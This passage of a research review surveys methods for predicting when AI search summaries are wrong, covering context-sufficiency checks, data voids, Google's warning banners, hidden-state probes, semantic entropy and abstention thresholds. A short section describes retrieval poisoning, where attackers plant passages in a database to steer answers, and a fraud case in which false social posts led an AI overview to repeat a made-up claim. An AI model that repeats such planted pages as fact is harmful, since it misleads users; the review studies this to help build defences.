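- how well the passages cover each part of the question
- whether a small question-answering model finds any stretch of text that it prefers to "no answer"
- whether the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, after it has processed the question and the top passages, resembles its state for sufficient passages

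They tested RINSE on pairs of cases that were as similar as possible, except that only one was sufficient. On average across six datasets, RINSE gave the sufficient case the higher score 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The prompt from Joren and colleagues scored 78.4% with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026. RINSE took about 37 milliseconds per question.

RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna comes partly from the scoring. GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no, and in 26% to 57% of pairs it gave both members the same answer, which counted as half right. A graded score would probably have helped it. GPT-6 Luna outperformed RINSE, 79.9% to 68.4%, on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which people wrote unanswerable questions about a passage. These questions are a good model for search queries that share many words with a page that doesn't answer them.

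SQuAD 2.0 also shows that a test with easy unanswerable questions can make a detector look better than it is. Counting the words that a question shares with the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time, but from unanswerable questions about the passage only 57.3% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also used RINSE to decide whether to call a model. They told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered 64% of the insufficient cases on average. RINSE reduced this to 51%, but it also reduced the share of sufficient cases answered, from 86% to 78%. If a tenth of all queries had insufficient pages, RINSE would prevent about 12 unsupported answers per 1,000 queries and block about 70 answers to questions that the pages could answer.

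*CLADE* (2026) criticises earlier work for giving the same "insufficient" label to text that narrows down the answer and text that offers nothing. For the question about who carved a village church's font, a page might say that one local workshop made most of the fonts in the area. A summary could usefully report that without naming a carver.

*S2G-RAG* (2026) uses a more informative check, in which a model lists the missing facts when the text is insufficient. The prompt tells the model to judge only by the text, even if it already knows the answer.

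A system can use such a list to search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product for businesses that does this. One test question is which of the two most-watched television finales ran longer. If the first search finds the two programmes but not their running times, the system searches for those. The system answered 90.1% of 824 test questions correctly. But searching again helps only if a reliable page contains the missing fact. Otherwise, further searches might only turn up an unreliable page.

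### When a sufficient page is wrong

The definition of sufficient context deliberately allows the text to contain a wrong answer. The room 404 example meets the definition even though the story about the room at CERN is widely regarded as a myth. The satirical excerpt about eating rocks would also meet it.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) measured how three small language models respond to such pages. For each of 532 questions, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. One altered passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn as the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The models received each altered passage with four others that contained no answer, and a prompt telling them to abstain if they had too little information.

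The models answered 41.6% of these questions. Of their answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. With the same prompt, the models answered no more than 3% of the questions when none of the five passages contained an answer. They did much better than the models Chen and colleagues tested, probably because Setiawan removed all the supporting passages, while Chen and colleagues often left some evidence in place.

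One remedy is to ask the model the same question without any passages and abstain if it confidently gives a different answer from the one it gave with them. With this check, the share of misleading passages that led to an answer fell from 41.6% to 13.3%, but many correct answers were also discarded. If the model has no confident answer without the passages, the system keeps the page's answer, so the check is least useful for obscure queries, where this is likely to happen.

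### Data voids

A wrong page does the most harm in a data void, where few good pages compete with it. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) use the term for searches with little or no relevant data and for those whose data is "deeply problematic". They contrast "basketball" with "underwater basket weaving", which far fewer people search for and far fewer pages cover.

A sufficiency check should work well when no page in a data void offers an answer, but it fails when the only pages are unreliable. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes how manipulators coined new terms and built up material around them, so that anyone who searched for a term would be drawn further into it. Such pages would pass the check because they would be coherent, relevant and sufficient. To recognise this kind of void, a system has to judge whether the pages are reliable.

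### Google's warning banners

Google has tried to recognise both kinds of void. Since 2020, it has shown a banner above some search results when it can't find a good match for the query. In 2022, it announced another for searches where its "systems don't have high confidence in the overall quality of the ...", though it said this didn't mean that any particular result was poor. It had also introduced a banner in 2021 to warn users when results are changing quickly.

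Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, studied how often these banners appear. They collected 1.4 million different queries from social media posts that linked to a search, and ran them all on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% of the queries got a banner each time. At least 97.9% of the banners were for poor matches.

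Google could use those banners to decide when to withhold a summary, which would take little extra computation because it already computes what it needs to show them. However, query length was the feature most strongly associated with the banners, so a rule based on them might block summaries for long but ordinary queries, such as the one about oat milk in rye soda bread.

Banners for low-quality results were very rare, and they had disappeared by the third wave. The table compares their frequency with two estimates of how many results pages were actually low quality.

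| Share of queries | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google showed a low-quality banner | 0.021% | 0.015% | 0% |
| The sites in the results had an average quality score of 0.5 or less, out of 1 | 0.83% | 0.72% | 0.63% |
| The researchers' model predicted a banner with at least 90% confidence | 1.16% | 0.44% | 0.72% |

The banners were also unstable. Of the 301 queries that had one in October, 154 had lost it by March, while 74 other queries had gained one. In June 2024, Robertson and colleagues repeated the 301 queries 73 times, about four hours apart. On average, 3.2% of the queries with a banner had lost it by the next search. The researchers could not find a simple rule that explained all the changes. For 25 of the 90 queries whose banner came and went, it appeared whenever one particular page was in the results and never otherwise.

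Low-quality banners stopped appearing around August 2024, probably because Google withdrew them or made them much harder to trigger. Google also updated its ranking that month, but the update doesn't seem to have improved the results enough to make the banners unnecessary. Among queries that had a banner in both of the first two waves, the average quality score of the sites was 0.627 in March and 0.619 in September.

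While the low-quality banners lasted, people could also avoid them by adding "site:" and a web address to a query, which limits the results to that site. No query with such an operator ever got a banner. One query shared on social media limited a search for "covid vaccine detox" to Natural News, a site with a quality score of 0.

Robertson and colleagues used the queries that had received low-quality banners to train a graph neural network, which represents queries and the sites in their results as a web of connections. It found 78% of the test queries that had a banner, while a model given only the query's text found 57%. This is fairly direct evidence that search results reveal problems that the query's wording does not.

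The model flagged about 58 times as many results pages as Google had marked in October 2023, and about 29 times as many in March 2024. These multiples are rough because they depend on the 90% threshold and the model learned from Google's own inconsistent banners. Two people checked only its 20 most confident predictions by hand. The rule based on site quality scores flagged about 40 times as many pages as Google had marked in October. Google therefore seems to have marked only a small fraction of the low-quality pages.

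It is less clear which pages a better system should mark. Only 17.9% of the results pages with a low-quality banner in October met the rule based on site scores, so that rule and Google's system mostly picked out different pages. The scores cover 11,519 sites, and more than a third of the October results pages contained no scored site apart from social media. Obscure queries are probably the most affected. A site's score also may not reflect the quality of a single page. It would have helped little with the rocks question, because the joke was on the website of a real geological software company.

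The queries are not typical searches either, since people had chosen to share them. Robertson and colleagues estimate that Google users meet 38.5 million low-quality data voids a day, but this assumes that such voids are as common in ordinary searches as in the shared ones.

### Planted pages and independent sources

Someone who wants to deceive a search summary system can write pages that match a query perfectly. Setiawan cites an experiment in which attackers added five passages per question to a system's database and got the answer they wanted more than 90% of the time.

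A criminal case from 2026 shows that false posts can mislead a public search engine too. According to *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the FBI alleges that an Oregon man posed as an American football player for the San Francisco 49ers and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women through fake investments. He had described himself as an injured 49ers player on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn.

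Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to court documents, results from search engines and AI sometimes supported his claim that he played for the team. He also posted screenshots of an AI overview that repeated the claim, apparently to make his story more convincing. The reporting doesn't make clear whether he had planned to influence Google or just took advantage of the result.

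His posts would probably have passed every check described so far, because they were about the right person, agreed with one another, and answered the question directly. His name was presumably a data void before he posted, with few other pages to contradict him.

Comparing sources can catch some errors of this kind. Google's 2022 announcement describes a system that checks the highlighted words in a featured snippet against other high-quality sources. This works well for a fact that many sites state independently, such as how long sunlight takes to reach Earth. But agreement between sites is weak evidence if one person wrote all the pages, as the alleged fraudster did on three platforms. A better check would have looked for an independent source, such as the team's official roster, which would not have listed him.

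Requiring an independent source for every claim would be too strict, though. The parish's own page may be the only one that names the carver of a village church's font, and it may well be right. In such a case, the summary can attribute the claim to its source. "According to the parish website" adds only four words, and "according to his own Instagram profile" would have given the women a reason to keep looking.

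## Predicting a wrong answer from the model's own signals

A summary can be wrong even when the query is sensible and the pages are good, because the model may misread or misremember something. Some detectors try to predict these errors directly by estimating whether a particular model will answer a particular query correctly. Such a detector should not flag the oat milk question, which is unusual but easy for a model to answer.

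*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) orders these methods by how much of the answer they use. The methods that need the least compute use only the query. Others need the first part of an answer, a complete answer, or several answers to the same query.

### Predicting from the question's text

An assessor is a separate classifier that predicts from a question's text whether a given model will answer it correctly. To build one, a developer has the model answer thousands of questions with known answers and marks each response right or wrong. The classifier learns to predict these marks from the questions' embeddings. The developer doesn't need access to the model's internals, but must mark a new set of responses for a model with different weaknesses.

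In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built assessors for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained the assessors on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. The average AUROC across the six models was 0.81 on new TriviaQA questions, 0.66 on the birth years of notable people, and 0.44 on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", which is slightly worse than guessing. The assessors had probably learned which trivia topics each model was weak on, which would not help with arithmetic.

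A search company could train an assessor on a much wider range of questions from its own log, but reviewers would have to mark the answers. Zhu and colleagues avoid the marking with MetaUE, a small network that learns to predict an uncertainty score computed from the model's own output. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, MetaUE reached an AUROC of 0.717 on questions about news articles, while a much slower method that compares several complete answers reached 0.761. MetaUE's AUROC fell to 0.632 with a different embedding model. MetaUE also did better when it was trained on answers marked right or wrong instead of on uncertainty scores.

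### Asking the model whether it can answer

A developer can also ask the model whether it can answer the query accurately, allowing only "Yes" or "No". The system doesn't have to generate a reply. It uses the softmax function to turn the model's logits for these two words into probabilities, and the probability of "Yes" is called P(yes). If the logit for "Yes" is 2 and the logit for "No" is 1, P(yes) is about 0.73.

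Chen and colleagues, whose tests showed that a query's perplexity hardly predicts a correct answer, developed a refinement called Internal Confidence. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The next word normally depends on the last token's hidden state in the last layer. Chen and colleagues noticed that the most informative hidden state for judging whether the model can answer usually lies near that point, but not exactly there, and that its position varies between models and tasks. They therefore compute P(yes) from many hidden states and take a weighted average:

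IC = sum over tokens n and layers l of w(n, l) × P(yes | h(n, l))

Here h(n, l) is the hidden state of token n in layer l. Its weight w(n, l) is a layer weight multiplied by a token weight, each proportional to exp(−αd²), where d is the distance from the last layer or token. Chen and colleagues set α to 1, which gives the last layer about 72% of the weight, the layer before it 27%, and all the others about 1% combined. Token weights follow the same pattern, so Internal Confidence is mostly a weighted average of four values, those for the last two tokens in the last two layers.

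The table gives the average AUROC on two sets of factual questions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in words.

| Model | Perplexity | P(yes) | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.567 | 0.555 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.577 | 0.609 | 0.671 |

The averaging helped the two larger models but made no difference for the smallest. Even in the best result, a question the model can answer scores higher than one it can't only about two times in three, so this score alone is too weak to justify withholding a summary.

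The method's main advantage is speed. On the mathematics problems, Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per question with the Qwen model, while eight methods that require at least one generated answer took between 9.8 and 180.6 seconds. Only one of the eight had a higher AUROC (0.685 against 0.668). It used the probability of the model's answer and took 25 seconds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Internal Confidence still generally performs worse than methods that use the answer.

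Reading a probability is different from asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked six models for such percentages on trivia questions and got an average AUROC of 0.57. For two of the models, the percentages were barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.502 and 0.515.

### Training a probe on the hidden states

P(yes) depends on how a model uses the words "yes" and "no". A probe is a small classifier that works directly on the hidden states and learns from examples which patterns come before a wrong answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues deliberately used one of the simplest designs, the difference-of-means probe:

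1. Give the model a set of questions and save the hidden state of each question's last token in one chosen layer.
2. Let the model answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Average the hidden states of the questions it answered correctly (μ_true) and of those it got wrong (μ_false).
4. Subtract the averages to get a direction, w = μ_true − μ_false.

For a new question with hidden state h, the score is:

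score(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score measures how far the hidden state lies from the midpoint in the direction of correct answers. For example, suppose hidden states had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) for correct answers and (−1, −2) for wrong ones. Then w is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (1, −0.5). A question with hidden state (2, 2) scores 2.3, which predicts a correct answer, and one with hidden state (0, −1) scores −1.1, which predicts a wrong one.

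The next table compares the probe with the assessors and the models' stated confidence. The probe and the assessors were trained only on TriviaQA. Each figure is the average AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Assessor | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
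| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the assessors did slightly better than the probe on average and beat it on five of the six models. The probe usually did better on the other factual questions, which matters for strange queries because they are likely to differ from a developer's training examples.

The probe did well on simple sums, so its failure on GSM8K is not a general failure with numbers. A word problem takes several steps, and whether the model will get them all right may not be settled when it has only read the question. But Internal Confidence reached 0.668 on problems from the same set with a different model, so there seems to be some signal before the answer. That signal may lie in a different direction from the one the probe learned. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate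 probe on each dataset, most of the directions had little in common, although each probe worked reasonably well on new questions from its own dataset.

The probe gave robust results with only 160 training questions, and 2,560 were enough to match its performance with all 48,540. Middle layers worked better than early ones. Using the probe adds very little computation once the model has read the question.

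Some models occasionally replied "I don't know" although the prompt called for an answer. These questions scored even lower than the ones the models answered wrongly, so the direction seems to track something like confidence. The highest-scoring wrong answers were often close to correct and about famous people. For example, one model gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

### Does a probe find anything that the text lacks?

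Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the probe's better transfer as evidence that hidden states contain information about a model's own abilities that the question's text lacks. However, their assessors were simple classifiers on top of a general-purpose embedding. A classifier whose text representation was also trained for this task might extract more information from the question.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) made such a comparison using artificial logic puzzles and a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs through its layers four times for each token. The probe read the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in responses that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Kirin then fine-tuned DeBERTa, an ordinary language model, to predict the same thing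 from the text of the puzzle and those 48 tokens, and DeBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.770.

The tie depends on which answer is marked, which puzzles are used and which text classifier is compared with the probe. The model often kept writing after it had answered, sometimes giving a different answer, and the tied scores count the last one. When Kirin marked each response by its first final answer instead, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777. On a second, larger set of puzzles, also marked by the first final answer, DeBERTa scored 0.701 and the probe 0.683. Another text classifier, based on a Qwen model, scored only 0.552 on the first set. Beating one text classifier is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found something hidden.

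Both methods may largely be detecting how difficult the question is. On the second set, the probabilities of the 48 tokens and a few facts about the puzzle, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof, gave an AUROC of 0.681, about as good as the probe's. However, one of those facts was which option was correct, which a live system would not have. The probe also detected something besides difficulty, since in 73 pairs of one right and one wrong response to the same puzzle, it gave the right response the higher score 74% of the time.

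A search company can reasonably use a detector that works by recognising hard questions, but it has reason to try a text classifier first, because a small one can run before the main model does any work. Kirin's experiments don't show whether the text classifier would avoid the assessors' poor results on new subjects, because the training and test questions were the same kind of puzzle.

### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

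Beyond predicting errors, some research looks for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a tone.

Ferrando and colleagues collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active much more often for one group than the other, across all four types.

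One feature responds to familiar names such as Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine". Another responds to names the model does not recognize, including the misspelled "Michael Joordan", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". These examples are close to real names, so the second feature detects more than odd spelling. It was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

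To test whether the features affect the model's behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed hidden states while the model was processing a question. They added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the hidden state h:

h_new = h + α · d

Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. They seem to work partly through attention, the process by which a model draws information from earlier words. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced attention to a name in the parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it.

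Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and a group of features for known entities switches that default off. It answers when asked about Michael Jordan but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

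The same error can occur without interference. If a name is familiar but the model has no facts to go with it, the known-entity features may still switch off the default, and the model makes up a plausible answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

These features might help with some false-premise queries. A question about an invented drug or a non-existent film should activate the "unknown" feature, and a system could read that feature before any text appears. The features are a poor fit for the question about Einstein's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, because every name in it is famous and only the connection between them is false. Familiarity could even make a wrong answer more likely by suppressing the model's default of declining. The trivia-trained probe might fail in the same way, since Einstein's birth year was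 among its highest-scoring questions for one model. The "unknown" feature may also not help with "You can't lick a badger twice", which contains no name.

Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature, less tied to names, in an older Gemma chat model. In ordinary text, it responds to passages about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its activity just before an answer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.732, whether the answer would be wrong. The test excluded questions the model had declined to answer, so it covered only errors that the model's refusals had not prevented.

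### Reading an answer as the model writes it

If the query alone is not enough to predict a wrong answer, a system can let the model begin answering and stop it if the signals suggest the answer will be wrong. Logit Magnitude, a method from Zhu and colleagues, computes a score from the logits for each token and averages the highest scores so far. It stops the model when no new token's score has ranked among the highest for a set number of steps.

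The accuracy was nearly the same as with complete answers. On the news questions with the Qwen3.5 model, the AUROC was 0.750 after an average of 11.7 tokens and 0.751 after all 15.7. Stopping early saved only four tokens here, but it might save more on a search summary, which is usually much longer. It could also miss an unsupported claim in the summary's last sentence. Zhu and colleagues did not test long answers, and they report that the method failed with Llama 3 on questions about medical records.

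In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) track signs of doubt through a model's written reasoning. They use lists of words that express doubt or certainty to find directions in the hidden states that make the model more likely to produce those words. There are four directions, one each for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The final score combines how closely the hidden state aligns with these directions at the end of the reasoning and how uncertain the model's next-token probabilities are on average.

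The method needs no marked answers, and it beat established alternatives across three reasoning models and four benchmarks. Pushing hidden states along the four directions made the models hesitate on simple questions, which is evidence that the directions affect behaviour. For a search summary, the separate directions could be more useful than the total, because the summary should say that the search found little when evidence is missing, but describe the disagreement when sources conflict. However, the benchmarks were reasoning problems, so nobody knows whether the directions would distinguish these cases when the evidence comes from web pages.

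Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, so in many such tests a score that merely reflects length can look like a measure of uncertainty. Braun and colleagues therefore also compared methods with length held roughly constant, and theirs still performed best. Tests on search summaries need the same control, because a complicated but answerable query may also produce a long summary.

### Comparing several answers

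A model that has no real basis for an answer will often give a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this to detect what they call confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words.
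2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is a measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them.

In the simpler of two versions, p_k is the share of the answers that fall in group k, and the formula is:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a model without any web pages answers the question of who carved the font in a small village church. The five answers below are invented.

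| Sampled answer | Group |
|---|---|
| John Abbot carved the font. | A |
| The carver was John Abbot. | A |
| Thomas Reeve carved it. | B |
| It was carved by Thomas Reeve. | B |
| William Hart made the carving. | C |

The shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.05. Five answers with five different meanings would give 1.61, and five with the same meaning would give 0. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would flag this question.

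Grouping answers by meaning prevents false alarms caused by wording. If five answers all name Canberra as the capital of Australia but phrase it differently, the semantic entropy is 0. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.61, the same as if the five answers named five different cities.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten sampled answers per question. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final hidden states. The classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. The transfer results for the difference-of-means probe were more encouraging, but that probe used a middle layer and learned from many more questions.

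Later results vary more. Zhu and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.761 with the Qwen3.5 model on questions about news articles, but only 0.612 with a Gemma 4 model of similar size on the same dataset. In the mathematics test by Chen and colleagues, it scored 0.600 and took 152 seconds per question, 500 times as long as Internal Confidence.

Grouping also requires judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the exact date a television service launched and others gave only the year. The method grouped these separately and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

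Search summaries are hard to compare because they usually make several claims, and two summaries can agree on some and differ on others. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers. They tested this method on 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written about 21 people with a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. The method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. But for a summary with six claims, two questions per claim and three new answers per question, the system would have to generate 36 extra answers before displaying anything.

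The method also misses errors that the model makes consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The badger saying probably produces such an error. Its words have one obvious reading, so the model might give that reading in all five samples and treat the phrase as an established saying each time, which would put the semantic entropy close to 0.

### From trivia questions to search queries

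The experiments on these methods leave out most of what makes a strange search query difficult. Three of the main studies (Chen et al., Moreno Cencerrado et al. and Farquhar et al.) rely partly on TriviaQA, whose questions have definite answers. Farquhar et al. also used real questions from Google Search, but only ones that the dataset's creators had chosen because they were answerable. The same study used the earlier version of SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions.

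A detector trained on such data learns to separate questions that the model gets right from questions that it gets wrong. "What temperature does a promise fold at" has no right answer in that sense, and the best response is to point out that the question makes no sense. Its score is hard to predict, because P(yes) could be high if the model will handle the query well, or low because no such temperature exists. A search company would want to show the summary in the first case.

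Chen and colleagues defined an answerable question as one the model can answer from memory, and they used Internal Confidence to decide when to look something up. A search summary system looks everything up, so a low score before retrieval may mean only that the model needs the retrieved pages, as it would for a question about a song released last week. Withholding the summary for that reason would deny users an answer when search is most useful.

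Computing the score after adding the retrieved pages to the prompt would make more sense, but there is little evidence on how well that works. Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that came with their datasets because the models made too few errors when given them. Zhu and colleagues used datasets whose questions are about a given text, but someone had chosen each text to go with its questions, whereas a search engine can return irrelevant or wrong pages. RINSE, the check for sufficient context, includes a probe that reads the query together with the pages, but the probe predicts whether the pages contain an answer, not whether the model's answer will be true.

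Bad pages could also make a wrong answer look safe. A model asked how many rocks to eat would probably advise against it every time if it had no pages in its prompt. Given the satirical excerpt, it might recommend at least one small rock a day just as consistently, so the samples would agree and semantic entropy would be low. A high P(yes) would also be misleading, because the page appears to answer the question.

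Another limitation is that most of the results on hidden states come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. The difference-of-means probe gave its most consistent results with the largest model that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, but adding the entity features had less effect in larger models. Google could run these experiments on the model behind AI Overviews, but outsiders can't because they have no access to its hidden states.

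A useful experiment could be small. A company could collect invented sayings, false-premise questions, data voids and ordinary new queries, generate a summary for each from its retrieved pages, and have reviewers mark the summaries. It could then train a difference-of-means probe on the model's hidden states after it has read the query and the pages, and train an assessor on the same marks. A few hundred examples might be enough for a first result, given how quickly the probe learned from trivia. The most informative test would leave one kind of query, such as invented sayings, out of the training set and check whether the probe still caught the bad summaries for that kind.

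## Turning scores into a decision to answer, qualify or withhold

Even a detector that passed this test would only produce a score, so the system also needs a threshold for acting on it. The right threshold depends on how much worse a bad summary is than no summary.

### A threshold from costs

Let B be the cost of showing a bad summary, W the cost of withholding a summary, and p the estimated chance that the summary is bad. A good summary costs nothing. Withholding costs W whether the summary would have been good or bad, because the user has to read the ordinary links in both cases. Showing the summary has an expected cost of p × B, so the system should withhold it when

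p × B > W, or equivalently p > W / B = c

If a company considers a bad summary 20 times as harmful as a missing one, c is 0.05, and the system should withhold any summary with more than a 5% chance of being bad. The ratio can vary by subject. Misinterpreting an invented proverb might be only twice as harmful as not interpreting it (c = 0.5), while stating the wrong drug dose might be 500 times as harmful as stating none (c = 0.002). A 3% chance of error would then be acceptable for the proverb but not for the drug.

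C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to choose a category. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't always require an exact probability. With c = 0.2, the system only needs to determine whether the chance of a correct answer is above 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

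*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) states the same rule as exam instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. Declining scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and a mistake scores 1/(1 − t) points less, so c = 1 − t. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points and c is 0.1. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake, which corresponds to c = 1 and means a model should always guess.

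### From scores to probabilities

The rule compares c with a probability, but many detectors produce scores that only rank queries. A score is calibrated if it matches how often summaries are bad, so about 10% of the queries given a 10% chance of a bad summary should get one.

A score can rank questions well and still be poorly calibrated. Chen and colleagues, who developed Internal Confidence, also measured its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers across groups of questions with similar confidence. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on trivia questions, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.719 but a calibration error of 26.5 percentage points. A plain average of P(yes) over tokens and layers ranked the questions slightly worse (AUROC 0.670), but its calibration error was only 3.5 points.

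A system can correct poorly calibrated scores using summaries that reviewers have marked as good or bad. If reviewers find that 240 of 1,000 summaries with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 were bad, the system can treat a score in that range as a 24% chance of a bad summary. This correction leaves the ranking of queries essentially unchanged, so it can't fix a detector that ranks them badly.

### Why most flags can be wrong

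A flag from a yes-or-no detector must also be converted into a probability, which depends on how common bad queries are. Suppose 0.1% of one million queries are nonsensical and a detector catches 95% of those. The table compares two false-alarm rates.

| | 2% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical queries flagged (of 1,000) | 950 | 950 |
| Other queries flagged (of 999,000) | 19,980 | 999 |
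| Share of flags that are right | 4.5% | 48.7% |

With a false-alarm rate of 2%, fewer than one flag in 20 is correct, because only one query in 1,000 is nonsensical. Catching every nonsensical query would raise the share of correct flags only to 4.8%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to almost half.

A detector can be useful even when few of its flags are correct. If every nonsensical query would get a bad summary and every other query a good one, a flagged query has a 4.5% chance of a bad summary at the higher false-alarm rate. Withholding the summary is then worthwhile if a bad summary does more than about 22 times as much harm as a missing one. At the lower false-alarm rate, it is worthwhile if a bad summary does more than about twice as much harm.

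Small tests cannot show that a false-alarm rate is this low. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 ordinary queries, its true rate could still be around 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the usual 95% confidence takes about 3,000 ordinary queries without a false alarm. A detector's AUROC also cannot show what share of its flags will be correct. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that this share depends on how common bad queries are, while AUROC does not.

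Tools that look for fabricated citations in scientific papers have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such tools on bibliography entries, more than half of them fake. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 41% of the real entries. About 71% of its flags were right in that test, but only 4% would be right if 2% of entries were fake, a rate the researchers consider realistic. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the fakes but wrongly flagged only 5% of the real entries, so about 16% of its flags would be right at the same 2% rate. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, enough to make a usable detector unusable.

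### Risk and coverage

Selective prediction is the study of systems that may decline to answer. It describes each threshold by two numbers. Coverage is the share of queries that get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For the ten invented queries scored earlier, which ranged from "weather tomorrow" to random characters, the results are:

| Show summaries with scores up to | Summaries shown | Bad ones among them | Coverage | Risk |
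|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 2 | 70% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 1 | 20% | 50% |

A risk-coverage curve plots these pairs for all thresholds, and a smaller area under the curve is better. Risk normally falls as coverage falls. Here it rises at the end because one of the last two remaining queries is "disregard", which the detector rated as familiar but the system mishandled.

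Measures that combine coverage and risk can mislead. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. One answers only 5% of the questions and is right on 99% of those, while the other answers 80% and is right on 90%. Of all the questions, the first gets fewer wrong (0.05% against 8%) and the second gets more right (72% against 4.95%). Neither figure shows which model is better at declining questions it would get wrong. A fair comparison has to measure both at the same coverage, since the second might also be 99% correct on its most confident 5%.

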